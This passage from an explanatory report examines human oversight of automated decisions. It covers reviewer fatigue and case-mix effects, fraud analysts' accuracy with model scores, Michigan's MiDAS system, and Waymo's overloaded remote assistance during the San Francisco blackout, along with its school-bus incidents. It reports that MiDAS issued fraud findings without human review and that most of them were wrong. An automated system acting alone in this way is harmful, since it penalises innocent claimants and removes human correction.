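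Zhang and colleagues' fatigue method, mentioned earlier, assumes that accuracy follows a fixed curve as work accumulates. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, so it can also adapt when someone recovers, for example after lunch. It sends the reviewer more cases when they are doing well and fewer after a run of mistakes. It was consistently more accurate than standard referral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but all the reviewers were simulated.

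The method would be harder to use for card fraud because it relies on quick feedback about whether an analyst's last decisions were right. If an analyst wrongly clears a payment, the complaint may arrive a week later, too late to be much use in judging how tired the analyst is that day. A bank could get faster feedback by adding old cases with known answers to the queue.

The mix of cases can also change people's judgement. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that the rare class makes up a far larger share of the cases referral methods pick than of the data. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods referred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class.

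Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People made more mistakes on whichever class dominated the queue. The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times, as students do in a multiple-choice test when the answer is "B" five times in a row.

This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect in radiology, where people miss the rare class. In a queue where 92% of alerts are false, the first effect would lead analysts to accuse honest customers, while the low-prevalence effect would lead them to clear fraudulent payments. Experienced analysts know that most alerts are false, so they may be less prone to the first effect than volunteers sorting galaxies. But the share of false alerts can change suddenly when a bank moves its threshold. Telling analysts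 roughly what share to expect could help, although neither study tested this on fraud.

### Do scores and explanations help real fraud analysts?

In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) tested how professional fraud analysts react to a model's output, which simulated analysts can't show. They used real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of which details had influenced the score.

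Analysts in the study were most accurate, but also slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score lowered their accuracy, and explanations restored only part of what was lost. This fits the automation-bias experiments with clinicians, though the study involved very few analysts.

Lower accuracy on each case can still be worthwhile if the team has far more alerts than it can open. Suppose analysts check 100 alerts a day and recognise 90% of the frauds among them. If a score let them check 130 equally risky alerts but they recognised only 80% of the frauds, they would still find about 16% more fraud. They would probably also make more false accusations. The additional alerts would usually be less risky than the first 100, so a bank would have to measure the trade-off.

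*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe et al., 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that the explanations helped. The FiFAR researchers cite the same study as a sign that a model's advice may make decisions faster and more accurate. Both can be true, because a score can be useful even if its explanation adds nothing. The evidence is too thin to say that showing scores generally helps fraud analysts, but a bank could test this by hiding them on a random share of alerts.

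### Michigan's unemployment system, 2013 to 2015

Benefit agencies also look for fraud among large numbers of honest claims. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared claims with other records, such as the wages employers reported, and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It could then make a fraud finding without a human decision.

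A mismatch could easily have an innocent cause. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other nine. Spread evenly, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have worked the whole quarter and hidden it.

MiDAS sent people in this position a questionnaire. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud by default. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. People could have to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

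The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates imply about 44,000 wrong findings, nearly 10,000 of them in cases where a person had been involved.

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much staff helped. They may have received cases with stronger evidence, or cases in which the claimant had replied. The figures also cover only findings of fraud, so they leave out any cases in which staff correctly cleared someone the software suspected.

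Even so, an error rate of 44% is very high for decisions with such severe penalties. "Some human involvement" could mean much less than a full investigation. An employee who looked only at the claim and the employer's report would see the same mismatch the software had detected, and a missing reply could look like an admission. Fraud also requires intent, which wage records can't show. The agency had cut its staff when it automated the work, so the remaining employees had less time to investigate. Automation bias may have contributed, but even a careful reviewer could easily have reached the wrong conclusion from such an incomplete file.

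Card investigators have an advantage because they phone the customer, who usually knows whether the payment was genuine. Michigan's procedure left it to claimants to respond, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. A wrong finding could therefore stand for months without anyone at the agency hearing the claimant's side.

MiDAS referred cases because of data mismatches, not because a model was unsure. It had no estimate of how often a given mismatch turned out to be fraud. Only 15% of the findings made by software alone were right, so a well-calibrated confidence score would have averaged 15% on them. Almost any reasonable threshold would then have sent nearly all of them to a person, who would still have needed to contact the claimant to do much better than the software.

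The agency stopped relying on software alone to make fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

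## Waymo's San Francisco blackout: many requests for help at once

Unlike Michigan's software, which had no way to signal that it was unsure about a claim, Waymo's driverless taxis can send a question to a person in a distant office when they are unsure how to proceed. This is self-flagging in a strict sense, but a car may have to wait in the road for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco made many cars send similar questions at the same time.

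### Advice from a remote agent

Waymo calls this remote assistance. The car's software does all the steering and braking. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents respond to requests rather than watch particular cars, and the car can reject their advice. An agent might check whether a car is clean, point out a closed lane or suggest a path around an obstacle.

Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently continue, and they resolve most requests before an agent replies, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). A slow reply to such a request does little harm. But when a car requests confirmation that it can cross a junction with a dark traffic light, it waits for the reply.

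### The evening of 20 December 2025

Fortune reports that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company PG&E's customers in the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it could go.

The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) and from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

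| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park or recall cars |
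| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, presumably because cars still had to cross junctions without working traffic lights to park or return to a depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

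Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The cars therefore made most crossings without a long stop, but a few stopped cars can block a street.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and believes its busy staff left many unrecorded. A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, once for 53 minutes, and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

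### Why enough agents on most days can be far too few

Staffing based on ordinary days works if cars need help for unrelated reasons, because their requests then rarely coincide. One car may be blocked by a fallen branch and another by a badly parked lorry. The queue formula given earlier also assumes that cases arrive independently.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every five hours, and an agent takes a minute to answer. During a blackout, each car requests help after every ten minutes of driving, on average.

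| | Ordinary day | Start of the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per car | One every five hours | Six an hour |
| Questions from the fleet | 200 an hour | 6,000 an hour |
| Agents needed to keep up | 4 | More than 100 |

Seven agents would be plenty on an ordinary day, when at least one would be free for about 94% of questions. In the blackout, they could answer only seven questions a minute. If cars can't move without an answer, about 590 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

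The queue would eventually stop growing, because waiting cars send no new requests. Each answer lets one car drive for ten minutes, so seven answers a minute would keep about 70 cars moving. The other 930 would be stopped, each waiting more than two hours for its next answer.

Records from ordinary days would not show this risk. If cars asked questions independently of one another, nearly every hour would bring between 170 and 230 questions. A larger fleet would look even safer, because random variations partly cancel out. With 10,000 cars, the hourly total would usually stay within about 5% of the average, so the company could run with fewer spare agents per car. But a blackout that affected all 10,000 cars would require more than 1,000 agents.

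In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for about every 43 cars if the whole fleet is on the road. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it plans staffing from expected trips and past requests by city and time of day. This method suits requests that arise independently of one another.

Waymo has not published the rate of requests during the blackout. At the hypothetical rate, its 829 cars would have sent almost 5,000 requests an hour, while 70 agents could answer 4,200. Even with agents reassigned from every other city, Waymo would have fallen behind, and not all of those agents are trained for every kind of request.

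### Waiting cars block other cars

A car waiting for help may block the one behind it, whereas a scan waiting for a radiologist doesn't physically hold up other scans. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed cars blocking each other in images from the blackout and described this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis he published at Stanford. He points out that clearing such a jam may mean releasing certain cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

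If three cars are waiting in line at a dark junction and an agent answers the third one first, that car is still blocked by the two ahead, and it may have to request help again when it reaches the junction. Smith speculates that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests could make delays grow even faster than a shortage of agents would. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since created a way to prioritise problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

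A car's behavior while it waits for help matters as much as how long it waits. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck operator, requires its trucks to stay safe if no agent responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve its rating as a vehicle that needs no human backup. He also warns that a disaster could cut the wireless connection, in which case having more agents wouldn't help.

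### Waymo's remedy: asking less often

Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so they can cross junctions with dark traffic signals "more decisively". Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of help requests from cars there. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

Waymo has reasonable grounds for this. It adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new. Its lawyer told regulators that the checks were biased towards asking and had worked in smaller outages, according to CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo also maintains that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. Under Chow's rule, the more harm a referral does, the lower the confidence a system needs to act without one, and a question that leaves a car standing in a junction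 does far more harm than one that only takes a minute of an agent's time.

Marking a region also establishes for every car at once that the power is out, so the cars don't need to send separate requests to confirm it. Each car must still decide when it is its turn to cross, which differs each time, and the remedy works for that decision only if the car gets it right without help.

A company might also lower the threshold only because it has too few staff, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts. To tell whether Waymo's change is safe, outsiders would need to know how often agents' answers changed the car's planned move. If that happened once in 10,000 questions, the checks added little, but if it happened once in 50, cars that stop asking would make many wrong moves. Markey requested this figure, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

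A wrong decision to cross would not necessarily cause a crash, since the car still brakes for other road users, which it never relied on agents to do. But it does not always handle unusual conditions well. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred the cars from freeways after some drove through construction zones.

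Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, blames Waymo's operations more than the cars' software. He told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo suspended it about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the hypothetical fleet, more than half of the cars would have stopped within ten minutes, so an alert is useful only if someone acts on it almost immediately.

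Koopman worries more about an earthquake, which could confuse cars in ways that information about power cuts would not resolve. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote staff for major failures. Both think large fleets should need additional permits. Backup staff would shorten the queue without removing the human check, but the company would have to pay people who are idle on most days.

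### What Waymo disclosed, and what it kept back

On 9 January 2026 Waymo told a CPUC judge that the number of stopped cars was confidential. Three weeks later it released the count of long stops. The city still did not know how long each of these stops lasted or where it happened, which it wanted for disaster planning. The city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

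At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not give its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would be able to respond faster. The same month, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it had questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.

Waymo argues that competitors could learn from such figures, and that the raw number of requests means little because cars resolve most of them alone. The second point is fair, but Waymo could instead publish how often cars had to wait for an answer and for how long, which would show how close the queue comes to its limit.

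Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for new standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). His letter cited reports that the controls that let emergency workers move the cars had not worked properly. ABC7 does not link the gridlock to a backlog of requests for help, so the incident does not show whether the December remedy works.

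### A school bus and a wrong answer

In San Francisco, the answers came too late. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in which an answer came in time but was wrong.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for it. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

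The flag had worked, and the car had correctly stopped and requested help when its software was uncertain about a dangerous case. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit something it detects, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer to a factual question it could not settle itself.

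Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely to explain the error, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines and the typical 150-millisecond delay from Waymo's US centres would hardly matter when the bus was stationary. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The possible harms here are as unequal as in the river study, where a fallible reviewer should never check an alarm. When a car has stopped for what may be a school bus, a wrong "No" from a remote agent sends it past children, while a correct one only saves it a short wait. Waymo could keep the car still until its own sensors show that the bus's arms are in, or require two agents to agree. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be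 judged on whether they are safe enough together, and this case shows why testing the car alone is not enough.

### Cars that passed buses on their own judgement

Other Waymo cars passed school buses because of their own software's mistakes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the problem to an update that reached most cars in mid-September 2025. A car would stop or slow down for a bus, wrongly conclude that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The report mentions no requests to agents, so these appear to be confident errors that the software didn't flag.

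Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour and no collisions. It found the first case through its own monitoring and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The update could not have prevented the January incident, in which the car requested help and followed the response.

People outside the company found many of the errors too. Austin's school district had videos of 20 illegal passes of its buses by December, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The cameras on the buses record passing traffic whether or not a car has requested help, so they provide a check on cases the cars didn't flag. There may be no such record at an intersection where the traffic lights are out.

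In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the car.
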